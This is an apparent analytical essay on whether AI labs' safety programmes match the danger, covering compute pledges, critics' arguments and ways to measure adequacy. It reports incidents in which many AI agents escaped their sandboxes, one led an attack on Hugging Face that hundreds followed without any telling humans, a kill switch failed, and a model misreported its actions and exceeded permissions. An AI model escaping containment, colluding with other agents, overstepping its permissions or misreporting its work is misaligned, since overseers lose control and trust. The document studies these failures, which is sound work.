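A team with little political capital gains the most from a public promise of resources, because it can cite the promise when a manager turns down a request. This only works if both the team and the manager can tell whether the company is keeping the promise. The promise therefore has to state what the amount is measured against, what dates it covers and who receives the resources, and someone outside the company has to be able to check whether it is kept.

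The *base* is the total that the company's promised share is taken from. In 2023, OpenAI named as its base the computing power it had secured by then, but did not publish the amount. A share of a past total also becomes a smaller part of the current total as the company grows. If a lab's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of the original amount is 10 percent of the lab's total after one year, 5 percent after two and 2.5 percent after three.

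Over the four years, such a lab would have 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of computing power, or 15 in all. The most generous schedule that Kahn's source mentioned would use 0.8 of a unit, or 5.3 percent of the total, and the others would use 0.2, or 1.3 percent. On those less generous schedules, OpenAI would have promised the problem it called vital less than half the 3 percent share that Shlegeris imagines for ten people at a company that hardly cares. A reader of *Ten people on the inside* made much the same comparison, as a reason to doubt that any such company would grant them that much.

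The *dates* should include interim amounts as well as a final deadline. With only a final deadline, a company can fall behind for three years without breaking its promise. OpenAI already set computing budgets each quarter, so it could have reported the safety programme's actual use once a year with little extra work.

The *recipient* can be a team or a defined kind of work. A promise to a team is easy to track, but it has no recipient if the company closes the team, as OpenAI did after ten months. Naming a kind of work avoids this problem, but the company also needs to state what it will not count. Otherwise, it could meet a promise to support alignment research by counting content filters and routine pre-release tests. The same problem applies to the computing power that OpenAI reportedly moved to safety in 2026.

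A checkable version of the 2023 pledge might read like this, with invented numbers. Between 1 July 2023 and 30 June 2027, research on aligning superintelligence will use at least 2,000 chip-years on a stated type of chip, with at least 400 each year. Work on current products will not count. If the company reorganises, the right to this computing time will pass to whichever teams take over the research. An outside assessor will publish the total every July.

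The outside check is the hardest part to arrange. OpenAI assured the senators that it was keeping its promise, but they had no records to check this against. Employees had the knowledge but also strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit documents.

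By November 2026 OpenAI had begun to let outsiders look at some of the relevant evidence. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduces four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which evaluate AI models, and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Depending on the task, they can examine source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models still in training, and speak to the staff responsible. Their assignments concern the models and safeguards, and none includes checking how much computing power the safety teams receive.

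The assessors' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for Apollo, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The restriction on conversations would hamper an inquiry into why managers turned down a team's requests more than a check on computing power, which could rely on usage records.

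In September Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Zvi welcomes the November pilot but argues that it falls short of that promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as meeting a different commitment, the voluntary White House accord on AI, and did not mention Altman's. The pilot may yet lead to fuller access. But "employee-level access" is almost as hard to verify as "20 percent", because employees have different permissions. To make it verifiable, OpenAI would have to state which systems and records an assessor may open.

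## How critics argue that the gap is too wide

Many people inside and outside the labs think the labs' safety work falls well short of the danger, but they disagree about what is missing. Some want more researchers, and some want more time. Others think the existing research could not succeed at any scale, or that the labs ignore what older industries know about preventing disasters. A further group thinks safety teams do harm by making a reckless project look responsible. Doubling a lab's alignment staff would therefore please some of these critics and worry others.

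### Too few people

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, based his argument on headcounts in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He estimated that the world had about 300 full-time technical safety researchers and at least 100,000 machine learning researchers, a ratio of roughly 1 to 300. He guessed the larger figure from the 30,000 people who attended a single conference in 2021. At OpenAI, about 7 of some 400 employees, less than 2 percent, worked on *scalable alignment*, the task of aligning systems too capable for people to supervise.

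The worldwide ratio exaggerates the gap, because much machine learning research, such as work on reading medical scans, does not bring dangerous AI closer. The OpenAI figure is better evidence, though it leaves out staff who worked on other safety problems. Aschenbrenner did not blame the company, because he believed it would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but could find few excellent ones. He wanted the world's best machine learning scientists to join billion-dollar projects on the scale of the moon landing or Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop covid vaccines.

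Later that year OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured so far, which partly gave him what he wanted. The team then ran short of computing power, so hiring good people was not enough to close the gap.

Olson made the same kind of argument in March 2026, citing the 373 safety staff Glass.ai had found on public web pages. She wrote that they might fit on one transatlantic flight. Her conclusion, like Aschenbrenner's, holds only if the count is roughly right, staff numbers fairly measure effort, and more effort would make AI safer.

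The labs dispute the count. Anthropic replies that safety work is spread across all its key teams. That is probably true, but it is a weaker defense than it seems, because a lab could spread safety work across every department and still have only a few people studying how to supervise a system more capable than they are.

The link between effort and results is easier to dispute. Olson's column, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, contains a good counterexample. About a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 employees, or 0.3 percent, did most of its work on predicting how proteins fold. Olson uses this to show how few people tech firms assign to the humanitarian projects that earn them praise. But the work won DeepMind's chief executive a Nobel Prize, so the team's share of staff was a poor guide to what it could achieve.

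Unlike alignment researchers, the protein team could compare a predicted structure with one measured in a laboratory, so they knew when they were wrong. A small share of staff can be enough for a problem whose answers are that easy to check. Olson and Aschenbrenner have a stronger argument about the work that comes after a discovery, such as auditing and monitoring every new model, because the amount of that work grows with the company.

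### Too little time

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and more than 100 million people saw the posts within a day or so. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

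He argued in an interview, NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), that AI systems are improving very quickly, that nobody yet knows how to control them safely, and that nobody knows whether that problem will be solved in time if the labs keep racing. Because the last step claims only uncertainty, the argument is harder to refute than a forecast of failure. A person who thought the safety work had a 70 percent chance of finishing first could accept every step and still want the labs to slow down.

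According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up his equity*, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared that it would have to, because a lab under pressure to race will "skip steps in the oversight process". He had worked there for only four months, and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

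Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* describes how a man who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic compared the two. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but felt compelled to race because they believed somebody less careful would otherwise get there first.

In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) quotes a reply to Coxon from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He said "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", and added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track.

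Coxon trained models, so he is a good witness to how fast they improve but a weaker one on the state of alignment. Hubinger runs the alignment work, and his admission was unhelpful to his employer shortly before its stock market listing. But Newton also notes that Hubinger had posted such warnings for years and had given a similar one in a 2022 talk. His reply therefore reflects a well-placed expert's long-held view and does not show that something had recently gone wrong with Anthropic's research.

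Researchers who spoke to NPR for *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) made the stronger claim that safety is falling behind. This claim is hard to test because no common scale measures progress in both safety and capabilities. Capabilities researchers have benchmarks that most of the field accepts, but around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined mostly measured capability.

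The incidents of 2026 give the claim some support. Over several months, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to isolate them. One of them led the attack on Hugging Face, and about 700 others followed. At most six agents considered telling a human, and none did. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that he had expected some agents to report the others. The investigators could not keep up with the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research "semi-jokingly" called their effort a "slop-vestigation" because they relied so heavily on AI systems to work out what had happened. It is hard to tell whether the problem was too few staff or too little time, since a larger group would have needed less help from AI.

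Coxon's conclusion depends on whether safety research finishes before capabilities research, not on which advances faster. Safety research could advance faster and still finish too late because it had further to go, or advance more slowly and finish first because little remained to be done. No one can yet estimate how much safety work is left.

### Whether a careful lab should keep up

Coxon wants the American labs to agree on a slower pace, and thinks the Hugging Face attack has made them more likely to do so. He is less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he says may require a temporary ban on improving models. The weakest part of his case is the assumption that a lab worried about the danger can do anything useful by slowing down before its rivals do.

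In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development if it could not make its models safe, though it said it would still keep to the old commitments if it had a substantial lead. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief scientist, defended the change in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*. He argued that Anthropic has to stay at the frontier to do experimental safety research and to have a platform to call for regulation. If it stopped while others went ahead, he said, it would have no real credibility to talk about risks.

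The claim about research is partly right. Researchers could not study agents that organise themselves into a group of hundreds, or models that notice they are in a test, until somebody had built capable systems. But plenty of alignment research does not need the newest model. Burns and colleagues used GPT-2-level models as weak supervisors, and much of the team behind AuditBench came from outside Anthropic's permanent staff. Researchers also need access to a frontier model more than they need to work for the company that trains it, and embedded evaluators now have some access. Kaplan could answer that outsiders have this access only because a lab chose to grant it, and that a careless lab might refuse.

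His point about credibility has held up less well. Coxon had left the industry when he spoke, but people listened to him because he had worked at the frontier, and he drew more attention to the risks than most company statements do.

In the Transformer article, Shakeel Hashim accepts the logic on its own terms: if OpenAI is willing to release something dangerous, Anthropic adds little danger by releasing its own model. But he objects to Anthropic's claim that it "cannot" commit to certain measures alone, when "will not" would be more accurate. The original policy was supposed to encourage governments to bind every company, and he thinks its failure shows that voluntary promises do not work.

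Kaplan and Coxon agree on more than their opposing conclusions suggest. Coxon compares the situation to *The Lord of the Rings*, in which people who see a rival carrying a ring of power conclude that they should carry it themselves. If every lab follows Kaplan's reasoning, each has to keep up with the others, and everyone has less time for alignment research. The reasoning may be sound for any one company and still produce a result that none of them wants. The obvious solution is an agreement among all the labs, and Kaplan himself said that Anthropic had hoped for a treaty or legislation.

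The companies moved towards Coxon's position within days of his resignation. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes a recent statement from Anthropic that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Amodei agrees with Coxon more than he disagrees. On 12 September he called on companies and governments to slow the pace. Altman supported him the same day and said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until 2027, citing safety concerns. These steps are costly, but they don't fully answer Coxon's worry, because a rule for handling conflicts between safety and speed works only if managers under pressure still recognise those conflicts.

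Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the call to slow down. He admired Coxon's courage but thought predictions of armageddon were irresponsible, and he called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". If a lab's experiments have become unsafe, Huang said, "we have to shut the labs down", and companies whose agents go rogue can face civil and criminal liability. Nvidia sells most of the chips that labs use for training, so a slowdown would cost it money. His argument still deserves a reply, because closing an unsafe lab is a tougher measure than asking every lab to slow down. But courts assign liability after someone has been harmed, and Coxon fears a harm after which nobody could sue.

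### The wrong work at the wrong scale

Yudkowsky and Soares think that neither more staff nor a few more months would make the labs' programmes adequate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare the present state of alignment research to alchemy and call on governments to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. *The Compendium* (2024), by Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and several co-authors, also argues that existing safety research is far too small for the problem and mostly does not address it. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a reply to a later series of essays by Aschenbrenner, says that technical alignment work "is not going to work" in the time people probably have.

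The critics are mixing two complaints. One is that the research is sound but a hundred times too small, which is a more extreme version of the argument about staff and implies that a huge programme could succeed. The other is that the research is of the wrong kind, in which case a hundred times as many people would fail in the same way, only sooner.

Aschenbrenner, though an optimist, made some of the most concrete criticisms of the second sort in his 2023 post. He admired the researchers who try to reverse-engineer neural networks, but compared them to physicists who hope to make a reactor safe by studying fundamental particles when someone is about to switch it on. He expected training on human feedback to fail for superhuman systems because people would be unable to judge the answers. He thought the most plausible plan was to extend human supervision step by step with the help of AI, and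 he was embarrassed that the field had nothing better.

To illustrate the difficulty, he described a future model that proposes a new AI system in hundreds of thousands of lines of code, along with a method for aligning it. Nobody could understand the code or the method. People could ask the model whether the method works, but they could not tell whether it was answering honestly.

Some alignment research has since moved closer to what Aschenbrenner asked for, which was experiments on current models that imitate the central difficulty of supervising a more capable one. Collin Burns, whom he had thanked for years of discussion, published such an experiment with colleagues that December. Their weak-to-strong experiment met Aschenbrenner's standard for the right kind of work, but its results were poor on the task closest to real alignment. The complaint that nobody works on the central problem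 is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, though the problem remains unsolved.

Pessimists sometimes cite alignment research's lack of success as evidence that the problem is too hard. Aschenbrenner had a good reply: the effort put into alignment up to then would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so its failure is almost no evidence about whether a serious effort would succeed. This reply gets somewhat weaker each year as the field grows. It also does not address Yudkowsky's main reason for pessimism, that methods developed on weak systems will fail on the first dangerous one, and more effort of the same kind would not solve that problem.

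Pessimists have most trouble defending the premise that no sufficient idea will arrive in time. Few people can predict scientific discoveries, and the people best placed to do so have often been too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* concedes that nobody can totally rule out a string of technical breakthroughs, and for that reason it supports some people continuing alignment research. It objects to plans that depend on the research succeeding. That position is easier to defend than the claim that safety teams are useless, and it is compatible with hiring more researchers as long as nobody treats their work as permission to build superintelligence.

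Several readers of Aschenbrenner's 2023 post doubted, as Großmann does, that the problem can be solved. One said it involves the interests of other animals as well as conflicts among people. Another replied that this sets the target too high, because a superintelligence that followed the wishes of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humanity, if not the best one.

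Another doubt is that AI systems' values could drift far over the very long run, even if each system aligned its successor fairly well. In the same way, each generation of our fish ancestors differed only slightly from the one before, yet people today care about things no fish ever did. Like Großmann's doubts, this one is weaker against Carlsmith's more modest standard.

### What other dangerous industries do

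David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of safety reports for major launches, including GPT-6 Astra. He resigned in autumn 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* summarises his charge that OpenAI fixes problems only after they appear, which guarantees that some will do damage first. His examples include the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent.

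Robinson wants frontier labs to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which use several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not cause a disaster. He had overseen the safety reports on 12 launches but, according to the extracts that Zvi quotes, had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns.

If three safeguards fail independently and each misses one dangerous event in 100, together they will miss one in a million. But the safeguards at a lab have to stop a system that looks for ways around them. If an agent finds one flaw that defeats all three, they will miss one event in 100, the same as a single safeguard. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 exploited at least one previously unknown software vulnerability. Labs cannot simply copy the safeguards that work for nuclear power plants,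 because a reactor does not search for weak points in its own containment. They have to assume that their safeguards will fail together more often.

A larger obstacle is the lack of an exact description of what the system should do, which is where safety engineers usually begin. The designer of a bridge can state the load it must carry and the wind it must withstand, and can understand the structure well enough to predict how it will behave under both. Labs want to build agents that can run a whole business and invent things no one has thought of. Nobody can write down in advance what such an agent should do each day, since a complete description would make the agent unnecessary. A list of prohibitions is easier to write, but no one knows how to prove that a network will obey even "do not break the law" in every new situation.

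Testing does not fill the gap. A pump that has run without fault in fresh water for ten years may seize within a week in the sea. Engineers can predict this without testing every ocean because they understand corrosion. An agent that will act in a world changed by other agents will likewise face conditions unlike those it was tested in. Researchers do not yet have a comparable theory of neural networks that would let them predict how it will behave there.

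Some alignment researchers accept all this and draw a harsher conclusion than Robinson's. Engineers developed these practices for things that have to work the first time, such as a spacecraft that no one can repair. In their view, if the labs cannot apply these practices to advanced AI, they are not ready to build it.

Besides outside expertise, Robinson calls for new science before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. He told Ezra Klein in an interview that alignment is a science problem rather than an engineering one, and that the obstacle is that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky about what kind of problem alignment is, although Zvi describes him as not especially worried about extinction.

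His comparison works best for the ordinary parts of a lab's operations. A nuclear inspector would recognise faults such as a kill switch that does not work, a test environment with a way out to the internet, and an incident that nobody reports. Joshua Achiam, who used to lead OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, called this core of the critique "substantial and correct", and said practices suited to the models of 2025 were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Zvi thinks labs needed better engineering of this sort long ago, but that it will not be enough for superintelligence.

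The main defence of OpenAI's approach is *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models step by step and learning from what happens. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" called it a massive success, arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned that through iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, regrets having helped to spread the idea. He accepts learning from experience where nothing else will do, but objects that labs release products with flaws they already know about, which speeds up sales and teaches them nothing.

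The older industries in Olson's comparison, aviation, nuclear power and drug making, took decades to develop their safety rules, often after catastrophes. Their history is awkward for both sides because it is evidence that an industry can become safe, but not that it can do so before its first great accident. A lab that hired a hundred engineers from these industries would gain their knowledge without repeating the accidents, at least where the hazards are similar.

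### Safety teams as cover

Some critics think that safety teams at frontier labs make the world more dangerous. They argue that a respected safety team reassures recruits, politicians and the public, which helps the company continue work that they might otherwise oppose. They also argue that research that makes a model better behaved makes it easier to sell, which brings in money to build the next one.

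In response to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, the reader who doubted that alignment is possible also argued that believing in a solution is dangerous. The belief encourages the industry to speed up and lets politicians think that clever people have the problem under control. It may even lead China to expect that it can copy American safety methods later. The result is "a credible illusion of a path towards safety", without any increase in safety.

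Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, said that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and was now dropping it, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks the company's policies have always concentrated on future catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as chatbot errors and the use of Claude in fraud. A bigger alignment team would not satisfy her, since it would add to work she considers overemphasised.

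Human feedback is the best example of the commercial mechanism. Researchers with a strong interest in safety developed it, and it turned GPT-3 into a product customers wanted. Amodei also co-led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, partly because he wanted language models good enough to learn from people's judgements. Critics think this work started the race years earlier than it would otherwise have begun. That is possible, but it can't be tested. Any company selling a chatbot would have had reason to look for a way to make it follow instructions. If another firm would have found one soon afterwards, the safety researchers brought the race forward by much less.

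Anthropic's lobbying is more recent evidence about reputation. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a draft federal bill that the company had been quietly circulating. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could halt the training of a model only by persuading a single court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order to halt training would lapse after 45 days. States could no longer require companies to publish safety plans, submit to independent evaluation or report incidents. If lawmakers viewed the bill more favorably because it came from the company known for caution, Anthropic's reputation for safety would have helped to weaken the law.

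Wiblin argues that lab staff who object loudly, and sometimes resign, have achieved a great deal for the modest effort involved, because many of their colleagues want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing talent they can't easily replace. On this view, employees who lend a lab their good reputation can gain influence by threatening to withdraw it. He does not conclude that careful people should leave the labs.

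The critics need to show that safety teams add more danger by speeding up the race than their work removes. No one has measured either effect, and this is the weakest point in their case. About half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, according to Kokotajlo, and the company kept releasing more capable models, which suggests that departures alone do not slow a company down. Coxon's resignation seems to have had more effect, since the heads of both companies backed a slower pace within the week, though the Hugging Face attack had already made that more likely. Outsiders took him seriously because he had been an insider. If every worried researcher had refused to work at a lab, nobody could have resigned in protest or said from the inside, as Hubinger did, that the company has no plan.

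Those who stay may also change the product directly. Olson notes that one person wrote most of Claude's constitution, the 84 pages of guidelines that shape how the model behaves. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith announced a move to the company to help design Claude's character. According to the cover argument, hiring a thoughtful critic improves Anthropic's reputation. But if so few people decide how a widely used model behaves, it matters a good deal who they are.

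The argument that safety teams provide cover for their employers is more convincing about certain teams than about safety research in general. It fits a team that may publish only good news and whose requests managers routinely refuse, because the company gets most of the reputational benefit of safety work and little of the protection. It is weaker when a team publishes unwelcome findings and can delay a launch, since this makes it harder for the company to look safe when it is not.

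### What each critic would change

Together, these arguments are not simply a call for more safety staff. The table shows what would happen if a lab doubled its number of alignment researchers and changed nothing else.

| Complaint | Remedy that its supporters want | What doubling the alignment staff would do |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | Many more good researchers, with money and computing power | Narrow the gap directly |
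| Too little time | A slower pace at all the leading labs | Help if the added work can finish before the next dangerous model |
| Research of the wrong kind | An international halt, or quite different research | Little or nothing |
| Weaker practice than in other industries | Experienced safety engineers, layered safeguards and new science | Little, unless some of the recruits are such engineers |
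| Cover for a race | Outside limits on the labs, and less support for them | Possibly make matters worse |

A critic can hold several of these views, but some of them conflict. Someone who thinks alignment research is the wrong kind of research has no reason to complain that a lab does only a little of it. A critic who thinks safety teams serve to make labs look more responsible than they are should not want Aschenbrenner's proposed recruitment drive to succeed.

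In November 2026, Anthropic partly addressed the complaints about people and time by moving technical staff to safety and delaying its next model by six weeks. These decisions did not address the third complaint, because a six-week delay makes little difference if the necessary science takes decades. The timing may also matter to critics of the last kind, since the announcement came 11 days after the company first sold shares to the public.

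More of the critics support slowing capabilities research than any other remedy, but they disagree about how long the delay should last. Aschenbrenner's recruits would need time to learn the field, and Robinson wants new science to come before more capable systems. Coxon thinks an agreement among the American labs would be a good start. Yudkowsky and Soares would want the halt to continue until researchers could show that they understood what they were building, and they do not expect that soon.

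## Tests of whether a programme is proportionate

Critics and labs could settle part of their disagreement if they agreed on how to judge whether a safety programme matches the danger. Possible tests include measuring spending, inspecting the organisation, checking whether a list of tasks has been completed, tracking whether problems get fixed, requiring evidence about each system, and asking outsiders for a grade. Any of these tests could wrongly pass a careless lab or fail a safe one.

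### A third of the research budget

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities.

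Spending a third of the research budget on safety means spending half as much on safety as on all other research, so the demand is larger than it may sound. Suppose a lab has a research budget of 100 and spends 5 of it on safety. To reach a third without cutting other research, it has to raise safety spending to 47.5, which is 9.5 times the current amount. To reach a third without raising the total budget, it has to move 28.3 from other research to safety.

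Nobody has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe to apply the one-third rule, and if every lab obeyed it, it would slow them all to a similar degree. But one-third is a round number that is not based on an estimate of how much work alignment requires, and it is the same for a company that builds a chatbot for train timetables as for one that is close to automating its own research. The timetable company would fail the test even though its product endangers nobody, and so would a lab that had adopted a cheap, reliable method that somebody else had paid to find.

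A careless lab could pass by reclassifying its spending. "Safety and ethical use" can cover content filters, data centre guards and the chips that run monitoring systems, so a lab could reach a third without hiring a single alignment researcher. A lab could also spend the full third on genuine research that fails.

### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022) offers a test of how a lab is organised. It grades a project from "token" through "improving" to "adequate", with higher levels on some dimensions. Yudkowsky wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project to build AGI would look like, and his colleagues published it five years later.

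| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate | Above adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who opposes aligning AGI holds the real power | A contract gives control of the technology to staff who understand alignment, not to the board | Everyone in command, board included, understands the danger and accepts that technical leaders may prepare to erase the system | Excellent: no local authority could undo the safeguards |
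| Research closure | Staff may keep a finding secret, at some cost to themselves | A closed group within the project guards dangerous findings | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and information goes only to those who need it | None given |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot walk through the building | Encryption and confidentiality agreements stop casual theft | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without unusual effort | Excellent: military-grade security |
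| Commitment to the common good | Leaders make vague, agreeable statements about sharing the benefits | Leaders openly favour a good long-term future for everyone | Leaders commit themselves to preserving human values and the rights of all sentient beings, and put avoiding disaster first | None given |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI will not simply do what they want | The safety group's technical work is neither obvious nor wrong | Someone able to invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited authority | None given |
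| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | The project can reach an unusual goal a year before the rest of the field | A two-year lead over everyone else | Excellent: one project that good researchers agree to join. Unrealistic: a single worldwide project with ten extra years for alignment |

A project has to be adequate on all six, so its lowest grade decides the result. Yudkowsky applies the same logic to mergers. If a project with adequate secrecy joins one whose secrecy is only improving, the combined project's secrecy is only improving.

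The strict standards come from Yudkowsky's forecast of a period, lasting at least a year, when a lab has a powerful system but cannot yet align it well enough to use it. During this period, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards and turn the system into one that could destroy the world. A leak then would be fatal, and a lab without a lead over its rivals would not have a year to spend on safety. A lab that trails its rivals therefore fails the standard on resources, however carefully it handles its existing models.

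One reader of the published version, CronoDAS, objected that secrecy encourages groupthink, because the fewer people know about a plan, the fewer can point out that it is stupid. Another, Ofer, noted that even perfect secrecy does not stop researchers from resigning and using what they have learned at a competitor. A third, lc, disputed Yudkowsky's example of the US National Security Agency as an organisation with "improving" resources. In lc's view, the agency does well at tasks such as breaking into a router, where even an unskilled manager can recognise success, but a mediocre researcher could bluff its leaders about AI indefinitely. The same weakness could affect a lab that hires many alignment researchers without anyone who can judge their work.

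Mitchell_Porter rejected the strategy behind the standards, in which Yudkowsky's good project would build a limited AGI first and use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Mitchell_Porter thought this amounted to a kind of world government run by a few people and would be too unstable to last. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague, replied that people would probably be able to build AGI years before they could fully align it, and that something had to prevent a disaster in the meantime. Someone who sides with Mitchell_Porter has much less reason to demand a two-year lead.

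Alignment mindset is the hardest dimension to grade. Yudkowsky accepts that people who lack it usually cannot recognise it, and he knew of no written instructions for learning it. In 2017 he trusted himself and Soares to supply it, and Christiano with reservations. A regulator could not use a test that only three people can grade. A lab might also pass the test by hiring an articulate pessimist and then ignoring their advice.

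Other dimensions, such as operational security, are easier to check. lc suggested offering an employee a bonus for extracting secrets from colleagues in another section. If the colleagues report the suspicious questions, security is working. This tests whether staff protect secrets in practice, not just whether they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

### A list of tasks

A lab could also write down what it has to finish before its models reach a given level of ability. Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) does this for Anthropic, where he leads a safety research group. He presents the list as his own opinion and expects most of his colleagues to disagree with at least a few major points.

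The list has no dates. Bowman arranges his goals around "transformative AI", meaning systems that could replace people in any job done remotely, including AI research. Most of the work falls in the period before such systems exist. By the time they arrive, he wants a lab to have done the following, among other things:

- trained them well enough that people can get a great deal of useful work out of them without anything going badly wrong;
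- built outside safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it;
- protected the models from all but the most sophisticated government hackers;
- prepared safety cases, and tests that reliably detect the next level of danger.

Safety deadlines tied to model capability suit the problem better than fixed dates, because a lab that builds stronger models sooner also has to finish its safety work sooner. Bowman applies this to the tests for Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which rank models by the protection they warrant. He wants good tests for each level to be ready by the time models reach the level below. Otherwise, a lab may train a model with too little protection and discover this only afterwards.

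The list's main weakness is that some items are vague. Bowman asks for alignment training to be "largely" solved, and a lab under commercial pressure would probably decide sooner than its critics that it had been. He proposes a good check against this, the "LeCun Test", named after a scientist who is sceptical about the dangers of AGI. The test is to imagine that a rival adopts a lab's safety policy and puts somebody in charge of it who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, the rival will still behave safely, or at least fail publicly.

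A lab could also be safe without completing every item on Bowman's list. He hopes interpretability will supply some of the best evidence in a safety case, but a lab might never get such evidence from interpretability and still find enough elsewhere. The list also includes staying close to the frontier, which he calls perhaps the top priority of the early period, subject to safety constraints. A company that stopped building frontier models would miss that item but become less dangerous.

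Since February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what safeguards its models need, has required the company to publish *Frontier Safety Roadmaps* with goals for its safety work and dates for meeting them. Outsiders can check a date more easily than a word like "largely". But the goals are not binding, and a lab can meet every date and still be too late, for instance if it delivers a new monitor in December as planned but a dangerous model begins training in September.

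Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same revision that introduced the roadmaps, so it may now face only some embarrassment if it misses a goal.

### The backlog of known failures

A lab could compare the number of new kinds of model failure it finds with the number it fixes, as software teams do with bugs. If it finds 20 in six months and fixes 15, its backlog grows by 5. A lab could use this measure without an agreed theory of alignment, and it reflects the growing load of recurring work that makes small teams hard to justify.

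The main defect of this test is that the number of failures found depends on how hard the lab searches, so a lab with excellent testers would look worse than one that barely tests. Suppose a lab moves half of its testers to other jobs and finds only 10 failures in the next six months. If it still fixes 15, its backlog shrinks by 5, and the managers can report that safety is improving.

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they have not seen, and it works for faults too. Two teams search independently. If one finds *a* failures, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the total is roughly

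*N* = *ab*/*m*.

If each team finds 12 failures and 4 are on both lists, they have found 20 between them. The formula gives an estimated total of 36, so about 16 remain undiscovered. If the overlap were 10, they would have found 14 and the estimated total would also be about 14, so they could stop worrying about that kind of failure. The estimate assumes that the teams search in different ways. It will be too low if a model hides some failures from everyone, because those will be missing from both lists. Even so, the overlap helps show whether a lab has found few failures because there are few to find or because it has few testers.

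Counting cases is also misleading because it ignores how serious they are and how they arose. A lab could fix 15 cases of awkward phrasing and leave 5 in which an agent deletes its own logs. A careful lab's backlog might also grow because the lab deliberately provokes strange behaviour in research models it will never release.

Repairs do not always last. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and more inclined to exceed its permission. A lab that had marked those faults as fixed in GPT-6 Astra would have had to reopen them one version later. It makes more sense to count a failure as fixed only when it stays fixed in the next model, although the lab then has to wait for that model before it can score itself.

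### A safety case before work continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* ties safety cases to deployment, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, which includes design, training and fine-tuning. The wider scope matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

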